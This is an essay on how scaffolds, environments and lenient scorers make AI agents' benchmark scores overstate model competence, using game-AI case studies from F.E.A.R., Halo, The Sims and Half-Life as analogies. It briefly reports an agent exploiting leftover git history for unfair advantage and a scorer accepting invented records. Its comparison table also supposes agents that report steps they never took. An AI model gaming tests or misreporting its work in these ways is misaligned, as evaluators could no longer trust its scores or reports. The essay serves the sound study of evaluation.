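# How scripted environments make AI agents look more competent than they are

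## What an agent's test score measures

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task over many steps. It reads a web page, a file or a game screen, acts, then reads the result and acts again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system trained to continue text. Developers test agents by counting how many tasks they complete, and readers tend to treat the count as a fact about the model, sometimes as proof that it can plan. Video game players have long made a similar mistake about the characters they fight.

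In *F.E.A.R.*, a 2005 shooter from Monolith Productions, enemy soldiers seemed to flank the player. A soldier under fire would disappear behind a wall and come out at the player's side. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006), an account of the game's AI from inside the studio, explains why. When the player's shots made the soldier's cover unsafe, the game ordered him to another covered spot, and he went around the wall because it stood in his way. Each soldier had a small planner for his own actions, but nobody had programmed a flanking manoeuvre, and the appearance of one came from the position of the wall.

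### Model, scaffold, environment, scorer

The *model* is the trained AI system by itself. A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and returns text, so it cannot open a file or press a button. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a "harness", is the ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions. It consists of the prompts, memory, tools, rules for retrying after an error, and the loop that keeps it running. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including its rules and starting state. The *scorer* is the procedure that turns a finished attempt into a number.

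Anyone who tests an agent is "evaluating the harness and the model working together", according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The guide also separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For an agent that books flights, the transcript may end with a cheerful message that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A test can score either the transcript or the outcome.

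### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works internally. If a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, one step runs roughly as follows.

1. **Observation.** The scaffold gathers what the model will see, such as the current folder and the type of command shell. The model has no other view of the world. Whoever built the environment chose what there is to see, and the scaffold's authors chose how much of it to pass on.
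2. **Prompt.** To this the scaffold adds standing instructions, which OpenAI's engineers wrote partly with particular models in mind, and a menu of tools. The menu includes a shell, web search and a tool for keeping a task plan up to date. A reader who later finds a tidy plan in the transcript should bear in mind that engineers supplied the form for it.
3. **Model output.** The model returns text, here a request to print the README. That choice is the model's own. The evaluator, though, has set the sampling temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and picked the service that hosts the model. Such settings can matter a good deal: Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one.
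4. **Parsed action.** Code in the scaffold sorts the text into a tool request, a plain message or something malformed. In OpenHands, another coding agent, a tool request becomes an action, a plain message ends the step, and an action that needs the user's approval waits for it. The scaffold's authors also decide whether a malformed request gets a second chance.
5. **New state.** The tool runs, the environment changes according to its rules, and the scaffold adds the result to the record that the model will see next time. Once the record passes a set length, Codex swaps it for a shorter substitute, so part of what the agent "remembers" depends on a threshold that the developers chose.

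Codex stops looping when the model writes a message to the user and makes no further tool request. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a loop that instead prompts the model to continue or submit its answer if it stops using tools too early. The default is one attempt, but the evaluator can allow more, in which case the scaffold scores each submission and lets the model try again if the answer is wrong. An agent that succeeds on its third attempt has therefore twice received feedback that its answer was wrong, which the task itself did not provide.

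The model produces only the text in step 3. That may still be most of the work, since picking the right command can be the whole difficulty of a task. The existence of the loop doesn't show how the work is divided between the model and the scaffold. It is more useful to ask whether the model or the scaffold makes each choice that success depends on, which we can call *decision ownership*.

### Planning and its imitations

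*Planning* means choosing actions to reach a goal by working out their consequences several steps ahead. Orkin similarly defines it for game characters as a search for a sequence of actions that satisfies a goal. A *reactive policy* is a rule that maps the present situation to an action without looking ahead. A *fixed script* is a sequence of actions decided in advance and played back whatever happens.

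Suppose three drivers are going to the same hospital. One has studied the map and knows which streets connect and where the traffic will be. Another follows the hospital signs. The third has memorised "left, second right, straight on to the end" and follows those directions exactly. On an ordinary day, all three take the same streets and arrive at the same time, so a recording of their routes wouldn't show which method each driver used.

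If the council closes a street, the memoriser drives up to the barrier and the map-reader finds another way. Where the road crew has put up diversion signs, the sign-follower gets round the closure as smoothly as the map-reader does, but the crew planned the route for him.

The point applies beyond driving, to any environment that starts in the same state and responds in the same way every time. In such an environment, one can record the actions from a successful run and replay them as a fixed script. One can usually also turn the run into a reactive policy, a table that pairs each situation the agent met with the action it took there. This fails only if the same situation came up twice and called for different actions. Neither the script nor the table looks ahead, yet both reproduce the run exactly, so a single success under these conditions cannot show whether the agent planned. This does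 not imply that current models are unable to plan.

### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, illustrated the general problem with an ant crossing a beach. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes how the ant angles right to ease its climb up a small dune, detours around a pebble and weaves its way home. He sketches the path and shows the unlabelled drawing to a friend, who might take it for the track of an expert skier, a boat beating upwind between islands, or a student's search for a proof in geometry. The ant has only a general sense of where home lies, deals with each obstacle as it comes, and is easy to trap in long detours. Simon locates the complexity of its path "in the surface of the beach".

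Simon then imagines a robot the size of the ant that follows a couple of simple rules, climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around whatever it cannot cross, and asks how different its path would be. His hypothesis is that a few simple properties account for the ant's behaviour. It has to be tested on that beach and on similar ones, because a plausible story about one path is not enough to settle it.

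Simon used the ant to introduce a bolder claim about people: "Human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple". He argues that most of the apparent complexity in what people do over time reflects the environment they are in. He limits the argument to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", though he believes it holds for the whole person. He also qualifies it by counting a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which the person adapts.

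With the second hedge, Simon counts a chemist's thirty years of chemistry as part of the environment, the beach in his comparison. Only a small set of fixed limits remains inside the person, such as a short-term memory of about seven familiar items and the several seconds it takes to store a new one. The rest of our problem-solving is learned and can be improved, so Simon is not calling people stupid. Part of his evidence comes from chess. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters could rebuild it almost without error, while weak players placed hardly any pieces correctly. When the experimenters scattered the same number of pieces at random, the masters did only marginally better than weak players had done with real positions. The masters had relied on familiar patterns, since a general gift for visual imagery would have worked on the random positions too.

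Whether a success is credited to the agent or to its surroundings therefore depends on where one draws the line between them. A file of notes that software feeds back to a language model at every step is memory in Simon's sense. The file belongs to the scaffold, but its benefits still count toward the agent's test score.

Watching a solver can still be informative. Simon works through a puzzle in which each letter of DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. A solver who works from the right, one letter at a time, and abandons a line at the first contradiction needs to examine only 68 branches, and careful inference cuts the final guesswork to six cases. Simon observes that once a solver has settled on a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the structure of the problem. An observer may be able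 to infer the strategy, and may learn about the solver's memory from its mistakes and how well it recovers, but a flawless run reveals much less.

### One number, several contributors

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a benchmark score as

*S*(*m*, *c*, *j*)

An agent's test score is the score a model gets in a given environment when a particular scaffold runs it and a particular scorer grades the result. Many combinations of model, scaffold and scorer can produce the same score, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model. Public leaderboards usually report a score for one scaffold and one scorer, and readers take it for a property of the model.

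The main example is ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent must fetch trade records page by page from a simulated data service, clean them and submit them. The service returns errors and duplicate records along the way. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 out of 100, but a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8. That makes it very hard to credit the high scores to the models' own skill. The scaffold handled the retries, page-turning, duplicates and submission, so the choice of model probably hardly mattered. The scorer also graded only the form of a submission and the agent's report about it, and it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

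More measurements can split the score into shares only up to a point. If evaluators hold *c* and *j* fixed and swap models, they get a fair ranking for that scaffold, but another scaffold may reorder it. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair problems, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. A scaffold may also help some models more than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible reason: a scaffold that forces an agent to check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. If so, the model's share of the score isn't fixed.

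A company buying the whole agent can rely on *S*, provided that the scorer is sound and the test resembles the job, because *S* measures the whole agent. Using *S* to judge the model alone, or the model's ability to plan, takes further justification. *The Double Measurement Confound* gives formal conditions for this, which require, at a minimum, that the model make the decisions in question itself and that the scorer track correct work.

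### False credit and hidden ability

A model can get credit for competence that came from the environment, from the scaffold or from luck.

The environment supplied the agents' apparent competence in *F.E.A.R.*, and a modern test environment can do the same by accident. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history, a log of changes to the code, that earlier trials had left behind. ComtradeBench shows that apparent competence can also come from the scaffold, the code around the model, which did the things that the faulty data service was meant to test.

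Luck is harder to spot, because a lucky run looks like any other success. On the ComtradeBench task about duplicates, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, control of the whole job and ran it 30 times. It tended to ask for page 0, an off-by-one error. The 14 runs in which it varied the request at some point all succeeded, and the other 16 all failed. The failures therefore have an identifiable cause, but whether a given run will vary the request is close to a coin toss. Anyone who saw only one of the 14 successful runs would have seen the agent notice its mistake and recover.

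Unlike these three, a bad scorer contributes nothing to the task and only records unfinished work as done. Evaluators therefore need *ground-truth scoring*, which compares the work with the known right result.

A test setup can also hide ability that the model has. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The effect was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and couldn't be reproduced exactly. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. These changes altered both *c* and *j*, so we can't tell how much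 of the 53-point gain came from each.

Underestimating a model matters most when the test is meant to show how dangerous it could be. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for risk, wants a score to reflect what a model could do with plausible further improvement, because someone may fine-tune a stolen or openly released model and it is hard to estimate the upper limit of what clever prompts and tools might add. A scaffold with generous retries and good tools suits this purpose, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model can recover from an error unaided.

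## How game designers make simple characters look like planners

Game studios want players to think enemies are cleverer than they are, and several studios have explained in papers and talks how they do it. The developers who gave these accounts had built the games and heard from players, so they could compare what a character's program did with what players thought it was doing. *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 talk about Bungie's science-fiction shooter *Halo*, began with the speakers saying that they didn't know how to make enemies intelligent but could explain how to make them look intelligent.

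### The planner inside each soldier

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* did plan, which shows that game characters are not all trickery, but they did not do the kind of planning that most impressed players.

Many games control a character with a finite state machine, which is a set of states, such as patrolling or attacking, with rules for switching between them. According to Orkin, the architect of the AI in *F.E.A.R.*, a character in that game had only three states. One moves the character to a destination, another plays an animation, and the third is a variant of the second that looks up the animation in a database. A soldier takes cover by moving to a spot and playing a ducking animation, and attacks by repeating a firing animation.

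The hard part is deciding when to switch, where to go and which animation to play. Developers normally write the rules for these decisions by hand. Monolith instead used a planner modelled on STRIPS, a problem-solving system from 1970. The planner starts with a goal, such as a dead target, and a list of actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the character can perform it, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. Firing a gun requires a loaded weapon and reloading produces one, so a soldier with an empty gun gets a plan to reload and then fire.

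Actions also have costs, and the planner looks for a cheap plan. It uses A*, a search algorithm that most games use only to find routes across a map. A* ranks each unfinished plan by

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost of the actions in the plan so far and *h* is an estimate of what remains to be done. In *F.E.A.R.*, *h* is the number of conditions that the plan has not yet met.

Orkin (2005), in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, describes a soldier who has a loaded gun and the goal of killing the player. The soldier can achieve the goal with a plain attack or an attack from cover. If every action costs 1, the plain attack has a cost of 1 (*g* = 1) and no unmet conditions (*h* = 0), for a total of 1. The attack from cover also costs 1, but the soldier isn't at a cover position yet, so one condition is unmet and the total is 2. The planner therefore picks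 the plain attack, and the soldier shoots from the open.

Monolith raised the cost of the plain attack to 5. Walking to cover and firing from there still costs only 2, so the soldier now uses cover whenever he can reach it. Orkin says the developers wanted characters to "look intelligent" by preferring cover. A player who sees the soldier run for a pillar will probably think he values his life. The planner worked out that he had to walk to the pillar before he could fire from behind it, but he prefers cover because a developer gave the plain attack a higher cost.

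A developer also put the pillar there. Monolith's level designers had to build combat spaces with furniture to hide behind, windows to dive through and several entrances. They also placed invisible markers at good tactical positions. Three times a second, each soldier's program collected the nearby markers, kept those that were valid for the player's current position, and sorted them by distance. The soldier seemed to the player to have assessed the room, but his program was choosing from positions a designer had already marked.

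Some markers had conditions. If a marker lay behind a table, the designer could specify that a character had to overturn the table first. The planner would then produce a four-step plan: go to the table, flip it, go to the cover position, attack. This looks like improvisation, but it is hard to say who deserves the credit, because the planner put the steps in order and a designer had noticed that the table would make good cover.

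Orkin also shows how much of a character's apparent temperament came from its list of actions. He describes giving the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy, to a soldier, an assassin and a rat. The soldier patrols a warehouse and shoots when he sees the player. The assassin runs through it cloaked, sticks to a wall, then drops down and swings his fists. None of the rat's actions can kill anyone, so the planner finds no plan for that goal and the rat only patrols, which might look like timidity.

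The developers hadn't staged everything, and they were surprised to see soldiers turn their heads to watch distant grenades land. A nearby grenade would make a soldier run or flinch, but those actions weren't valid at long range, so the planner had the soldier look at the disturbance instead. The developers had meant that action for strange noises, but it also suited distant grenades well.

The planner also let a soldier change his plan when something went wrong, such as a door that wouldn't open. But Orkin says that existing techniques could have produced any particular behaviour in the game. The studio used the planner because it had only one AI programmer and the combination of all the behaviours had become unmanageable. A player who watched a soldier overturn a table therefore couldn't tell whether a planner or a long list of hand-written rules was responsible.

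### Squads without a squad planner

The planner served individuals only. For squads, Monolith wrote something simpler and, in Orkin's word, more "ad-hoc". A coordinator regularly grouped soldiers who were near each other, and each group could carry out at most one squad behaviour at a time. There were four:

- *Get-to-Cover*: one soldier fires to keep the player pinned down while those without valid cover move to some.
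- *Advance-Cover*: one soldier fires while the others move to cover closer to the player.
- *Orderly-Advance*: the squad moves in single file, each soldier covering the one in front, with the last facing backwards.
- *Search*: the squad splits into pairs, who cover each other as they go from room to room.

All four worked in the same way. The squad code checked whether it could fill the roles, sent out orders, and monitored progress until the soldiers had carried them out or something interrupted them. Each soldier ranked an order against his own goals, so he might run from a grenade when he was supposed to be covering a colleague. The squad code picked each soldier's cover position from a list his own program already held, without analyzing the map itself, and made sure that no two soldiers got the same one.

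Orkin then introduces a category of complex squad behaviours, which includes flanking, coordinated strikes, retreats and calling in reinforcements, and admits that the game didn't have any. Pincer attacks were accidental, like the flanking described earlier. When *Advance-Cover* sent two soldiers to positions nearer the player that happened to lie on either side of him, with walls in between, the soldiers arrived from both sides at once. With a different arrangement of walls and cover, the same code would have brought both soldiers straight at him from the front. Retreats came about in much the same way.

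Descriptions from before the game's release give a different impression. A designer diary on GameSpot promised opponents who would "flank you" and work together realistically, and Orkin's 2005 paper lists flanking as something squads do. Neither statement is exactly false, because "flank" can describe either the path a soldier takes or the intention behind it, but readers will tend to assume both. Reports on AI agents use many similarly ambiguous verbs, such as "notice", "recover" and "check".

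The squads did have some coordination. The part of the system that coordinated them did no planning, but a programmer had written a routine that made one soldier fire so that another could move. Players misjudged how far this coordination went and where it came from. *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, a later chapter by Orkin, notes that game developers remember *F.E.A.R.* for its planner, while reviewers and players singled out the squads for praise.

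### Dialogue that follows the decision

The soldiers' shouting probably earned much of that praise. The same chapter opens with the team's motto: "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." Orkin saw no point in building squad behaviours that players wouldn't notice, so the soldiers talked constantly, to each other where possible. If the player shot a soldier, another would ask for his status, and he would answer that he was hit or all right.

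The squad code decided what each soldier would do, and the game then chose spoken lines to match. One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers not only gave each other orders but "actually DO what they're told!" Orkin calls this effect "smoke and mirrors". The program had already chosen the soldier's next move before anyone spoke the order, and the soldier would have made the same move without it.

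The last soldier left in a squad would even say something like "I need reinforcements," though the game had no mechanism for calling any. The player was going to meet more enemies further into the level anyway, and would assume that these were the reinforcements.

A soldier who stays put under fire looks stupid, but the line "I've got nowhere to go!" made his failure to act sound like a judgement. He seemed to know that he ought to move and to have found no better position. The line may even have been accurate, since the program had often failed to find one.

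So some of the dialogue reported real decisions and some reported nothing, and a player could not tell which was which by listening. Developers had attached the lines to the code by hand, with a good deal of trial and error, and nothing connected the choice of words to the knowledge that guided the fighting. Occasional mistakes revealed this. Orkin mentions the absurdity of a soldier asking a comrade "What's your status?" just after an explosion has blown off the comrade's limbs.

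Orkin wanted to fix this in later work by treating speech as another action in the plan, with its own preconditions and effects. A soldier would then shout about a grenade as a planned step to get his ally to move away. Such dialogue would have been decent evidence of planning, but the dialogue in *F.E.A.R.* as it shipped was evidence only of what the developers wanted players to believe.

### Battles that the level designer has planned

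*Halo*'s enemies used a simpler system. Butcher and Griesemer write in *The Illusion of Intelligence* that programmers were responsible for roughly the next thirty seconds of a character's behaviour, and level designers for the next three minutes, including its strategic purpose. Within the thirty seconds, an event such as an injury or the sight of a grenade would trigger a response such as charging, fleeing or seeking cover. To decide where a character should stand, the program scored a set of possible firing points by line of sight, distance to the target, nearby cover and the positions of friends and enemies. This is close to a purely reactive policy. When the interviewer in *Jaime Griesemer talks to CVG* (2002) said the allied marines had been impressive, Griesemer replied that *Halo*'s AI "was only concerned with shooting and not being shot".

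The enemies seemed tactical largely because of the shape of the levels. An enemy can't do anything clever in a corridor, so the designers built interconnected spaces where enemies could flank the player and seem more intelligent. The player could also flank the enemies and watch them react. These spaces tended to produce chaos, so the designers added what they called a killing zone, an open area between two positions with good cover. This kept most of the fighting pointed in one direction while still leaving room to flank.

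The designers also gave each group of enemies a territory and retreat conditions, such as a certain number of casualties or the player reaching a certain place. When a condition was met, the group fell back to somewhere easier to defend. A player who breaks through the front line and sees the survivors regroup around a strongpoint is likely to imagine that an officer ordered it. They could stack several of these arrangements, but saw no need to in about 80% of encounters.

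The designers relied on players to assume that enemies had larger aims. If enemies stand near a tractor beam's power switch, players assume they are guarding it until something shows that they are just standing around. The designers worked to hide any such evidence. By their own account, they mostly faked the enemies' strategic objectives, and players still felt they were facing opponents with a purpose.

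The designers also adjusted the range of the weapons and the distance at which enemies became active, until most fights took place where the AI looked its best. Enemies looked oblivious to danger when a player sniped from far away, and robotic when a player fought at arm's length. The designers made the enemies tougher as well, because playtesters mistook toughness for intelligence. These changes made players less likely to see a bad decision, but they did not improve the characters' decision-making.

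Later games in the series kept the same division of labour. Isla's *Dude, where's my Warthog?* describes how *Halo 2* gave its characters a "playground" where they could do as they liked, while the designer set the course of the battle by moving them from one playground to the next. His *Building a Better Battle*, on *Halo 3*, is more explicit: "Designer provides the strategic intelligence". His standard encounter is a two-stage fallback. Enemies hold a territory until the player pushes them to a second position and then to a last stand, where they break. In one example, each of three groups guards a generator. A group may hold its forward position while more than 75% of its members are alive, and its fallback position while more than 50% are. After that it makes its last stand.

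In *Halo 2*, designers specified each of these moves by hand, and the number of possible transitions grew with the square of the number of positions. *Halo 3* let them list tasks in order of priority, and an algorithm assigned squads to the tasks by minimising a cost function. This function could reflect how far a squad had to travel, how near it would be to the player and how coordinated the result would look. Isla sees both an opportunity and a danger in this. The designer "has abdicated his decision-making authority", and if the cost function is wrong, the characters "can look really stupid". While designers made the strategic choices, players could not see how well the software would make them.

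### Knowledge stored in the furniture

*The Sims*, a game about people's home lives, goes further by storing even everyday know-how in objects instead of in the characters. *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001), co-written by the game's designer, Will Wright, explains the method. Each character, or Sim, has needs such as hunger, energy, hygiene, company and fun. Each object in the house has a list of activities a Sim can do with it. For each activity, the object also stores a test of whether the activity is currently possible, the procedure for carrying it out, and an "advertisement", which states how well the activity will satisfy each need.

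In *The Sims*, a toilet advertises up to 70 points of relief for a full bladder, and an aquarium advertises 1 to 11 points of fun for feeding the fish, depending on how playful the Sim is. Designers can make an advertisement weaken with distance. A Sim that the player isn't controlling compares every activity that every object offers and picks the one that would make it happiest right now. The object's procedure then moves the Sim through the steps. The Sim itself has no instructions for feeding a fish, and the procedure for a kiss belongs to the Sim being kissed.

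Like Simon's ant, a Sim behaves in complex ways mainly because of its surroundings, though a player who sees it cook when hungry and go to bed when tired may well think it is organising its day. Engadget's *Will Wright explains what The Sims and an ant colony have in common* reports that Wright made the connection to ants himself. The ants in his earlier game *SimAnt* follow trails of scent, and he described their intelligence as "distributed environmentally". The Sims follow advertisements instead of scent.

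Forbus and Wright also describe an object that shows how the Sims make decisions. They changed a shower's appearance, renamed it the Joy Booth, and had it advertise large amounts of company, fun and good mood. The whole family and the neighbours used it so much that their friendships weakened and they lost sleep, and with early versions they carried on until they collapsed. A planner that cared about tomorrow's happiness would have limited its use of the Joy Booth, but the Sims kept going back because their decision rule picks the best thing available now. The same rule had looked like common sense in a normally furnished house. Forbus and Wright say the difficult part is putting together a collection of objects so well balanced that the Sims use them in "natural-looking patterns".

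Designers sometimes had reason to make characters less capable. In PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, Wright recalls that in early versions almost anything the player did was worse than leaving the Sims alone. So the studio, Maxis, had each Sim choose at random from its best few options.

Randomness was also enough in *The Sims 2*, according to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, a listener's summary. Maxis had built a complicated model of which urinal a Sim should use, so that a man would normally leave a gap between himself and the next user. The model didn't work reliably, so the developers replaced it with a random number generator. Players were just as happy to invent stories and personalities to explain the results. This is a second-hand anecdote with no reported measurements, but it suggests that observers can find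 reasons for choices made at random.

### Scenes that run from a script

When *F.E.A.R.* came out in 2005, many people told its developers that the soldiers reminded them of the marines in Valve's *Half-Life*, released seven years earlier. Orkin found this a little depressing. *Half-Life* had its own combat AI, but it is also known for scenes in which the characters follow a designer's script exactly.

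In Valve's 1999 account of the game's development, Ken Birdwell wrote that the first version had "some cool monsters", but they "did really stupid things" unless the player fought them exactly as the designers had planned. The levels and the technology also had serious faults, and the company started again. In the new version, the designers triggered events by the player's location instead of by the clock. A player who wanted more action only had to walk forward, and something would happen within seconds. The player might feel that he had arrived at a critical moment, but his arrival had triggered the event.

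Designers staged such moments with scripted sequences. According to Valve Developer Community's *scripted_sequence*, a level designer places an invisible marker, names a character, and chooses an animation and whether the character will walk to the marker, run there or appear there instantly. The game then puts the character in a special state to play the animation, and settings determine whether anything can interrupt it. If the designer names only a type of monster, the game uses one that is within range, or the first to come within range. A related tool, described on another page of the Valve Developer Community, overrides a monster's AI completely, so the monster follows the sequence whatever the player does to it. The game is playing a fixed script, but the character looks to the player as if he has seen something and reacted.

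A repair that Valve made to Half-Life in 2023 shows how designers keep players from disrupting a scripted sequence. In one famous scene, a tentacle smashes through a control room window, throws a scientist against the wall and drags him out. The animations had been slightly out of step for 25 years. Valve programmer Ben Burbank explains in PC Gamer's *25 years later, this Half-Life scientist finally bites it as Gabe intended* that even with the timing corrected, a player could stand in the doorway and shoot the scientist, who would then "play his animation in an insane way". Burbank therefore edited the level so that the scene begins when the door opens rather than when the player walks through it, which leaves no time to shoot. The change hides the scientist's faulty reaction to being shot but doesn't fix it.

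Valve also staged fights between soldiers and aliens, which let the company show off its combat AI with little risk to the player. The AI in those fights was real, but Valve chose when they happened. A script can also control just part of a movement. Combine OverWiki's *Half Life 2* records a commentary by Valve's Robin Walker on a narrow ledge in a later game, *Half-Life 2: Episode One*. The player's companion, Alyx, crosses it using a combination of AI and scripted animation, because the designers had to trade flexibility against how good the movement looked. A player watching her sees one continuous movement and can't tell where the AI stops and the script starts.

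### Possible counterparts in agent evaluation

These accounts can't show whether people who test AI agents make the same mistakes. Game designers set out to create an illusion, while most evaluators want an accurate answer. Designers could also find out whether a character had planned something by reading its code, which nobody can do for a language model. But people can be too suspicious as well. Someone who learned that the flanking in *F.E.A.R.* was an accident might wrongly conclude that the soldiers had no planner.

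Each counterpart in the table is therefore a hypothesis to test on a particular agent in a particular environment, and the table lists a result that would count against it. ComtradeBench, where the scaffold handled the faulty data service, already fits the last row.

| Technique | What players see | Possible counterpart in an agent test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels with cover and several routes (*F.E.A.R.*, *Halo*) | Flanking and pincer attacks | The environment offers so few useful moves that almost any active agent ends up on the right path | The agent still succeeds after evaluators add plausible wrong turns |
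| Action costs set by hand (*F.E.A.R.*) | A soldier who values his life | Standing instructions tell the model to check its work, and readers credit the model with caution | The model checks its work without the instruction |
| Dialogue chosen after the decision (*F.E.A.R.*) | Soldiers who act on spoken orders | The agent writes out a plan that has no effect on what it does next | When evaluators alter the written plan, the actions change to match |
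| "I need reinforcements" (*F.E.A.R.*) | A call for help that brings help | The agent reports a step that it never took, and the scorer accepts the report | The logs and the final state of the environment bear the report out |
| "I've got nowhere to go!" (*F.E.A.R.*) | A soldier who has weighed his options | The agent gives a reasonable-sounding excuse for stopping | The obstacle exists, and the agent carries on once evaluators remove it |
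| Territories and retreat conditions (*Halo*) | An officer directing the defence | The scaffold divides the task into stages and decides when to move on | The model orders the stages equally well without that help |
| Fights at a flattering distance (*Halo*) | Enemies who are competent in general | Developers choose tasks of the length and type that suit the agent | Scores hold up on longer tasks and other types |
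| Knowledge stored in objects (*The Sims*) | A person organising their day | Tool descriptions and button labels tell the model what to use and when | Scores hold up when the labels no longer give the answer away |
| Scripted sequences (*Half-Life*) | A character reacting to events | The scaffold runs a fixed routine for a difficult step | The model completes the step when evaluators switch the routine off |

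## What makes observers see intelligence

Bungie ran playtests to learn how clever *Halo*'s enemies seemed to players. Each playtest had 25 to 35 people who were neither keen gamers nor familiar with *Halo*. They played for an hour and then filled out a survey. The slides of *The Illusion of Intelligence* show the results of two playtests, one with weak enemies and one with tough ones.

| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
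|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of 25 and 28 people. If those were the group sizes, 2 of 25 players called the weak enemies very intelligent and 12 of 28 called the tough ones very intelligent, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But this was not a published controlled trial, and the slides don't include what else changed between the two tests.

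Even if toughness made the difference, there are two possible reasons. Players may have taken a hard fight as a sign of a clever opponent, or they may have seen more clever behaviour because tougher enemies lived longer. A developer writing for the trade site Game Developer favours the second explanation, arguing that enemies on *Halo*'s hardest setting mainly have more health, so they have more time to show what they can do. Bungie may have had the same idea, since the slides list "Lifespan" alongside "Tougher = Smarter", but the survey can't show which explanation is right.

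In other playtests, players failed to recognise deliberate design choices. Early *Halo* enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising them as an enemy, to give the player a chance to strike first or retreat. Players took the pause for a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it.

In *Halo*, the small foot soldiers called grunts run away when an elite, one of their commanders, dies. At first nobody noticed, so Bungie kept exaggerating the behaviour until every grunt fled every time, screaming and waving its arms, and half the time one of them shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" In the university lecture *Video Game AI*, Sturtevant quotes the speakers' estimate that even then "less than a third of our users made the connection". But Isla, who worked on the next two games, told an interviewer that the panic "actually read for players", as Game Developer reports.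 Neither cites a measurement. Both could be right if most players noticed the panic but few worked out its cause.

### Bots with adjustable skill

A better test would change one thing about a character at a time and separately record how well it plays. Laird and Duchi did this in 2001, in *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, with a bot for *Quake II*, a shooter in which players hunt each other. They built 11 versions that differed in decision speed, aim, aggressiveness or range of tactics. Each version played a human expert for three minutes, as did five people of varying experience. Eight judges then watched tapes recorded from the player's viewpoint, with three judges per tape. They rated skill and humanness from 1 to 10 without knowing which players were human.

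The judges' skill ratings only loosely matched actual performance. When the bot took 0.1 seconds per decision, it made 0.63 kills for every kill by the expert, and the judges rated its skill 6.3. At its top speed, about 0.025 seconds per decision, it made 0.93 kills for every kill by the expert but was rated 6.0. The version with the worst aim never killed the expert but scored 4.0, while two human novices, who made one kill between them, scored 2.5.

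The judges were also poor at spotting bots. They voted "human" 16 times out of 18 for the people and 21 times out of 48 for the bots. The version that took a tenth of a second per decision got only "human" votes. Superhuman aim raised the skill rating but lowered the humanness rating from 6.7 to 5.0.

Laird and Duchi call this a pilot study, and its ratings are noisy. The three comparisons appear to use the same reference bot, but its skill rating is 6.0 in the comparison of speeds, 8.0 in the comparison of aim and 4.25 in the comparison of tactics, so small differences between versions mean little.

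For his master's thesis, *Autonomous characters in virtual environments*, Wood (2005) put a version of *Space Invaders* online with six programs steering the aliens, and recorded 334 games. Players rated how intelligent the aliens were and how much fun they had, without knowing which program they faced. More complex programs did not get higher ratings, contrary to Wood's expectation. The most complex, a neural network that learned as it played, got the lowest ratings, while a plain movement script scored close to the highest-rated programs. The network started each game with random settings, so players first saw the aliens move erratically. Wood suspects that training it beforehand might have changed the result.

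Players who enjoyed a game more also tended to rate its aliens as more intelligent. The correlation was modest, between 0.24 and 0.52 within each of the six versions. Clever aliens may make a game more fun, or people who are having fun may rate everything more highly. An evaluator who is pleased with an agent's result could likewise overrate the agent's intelligence.

### Triangles, a therapist and a snooker player

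People see intentions in things far simpler than a game character. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, while all the others wrote about living beings, mostly people. The structure they saw was real, because the psychologists had arranged every movement, but they credited the shapes with the film-makers' intentions, much as *Halo*'s players credited enemies with the level designer's strategy.

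ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, is best known for a script that imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a stock reply. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could ask what made them think so, even though it stored no information about hatred.

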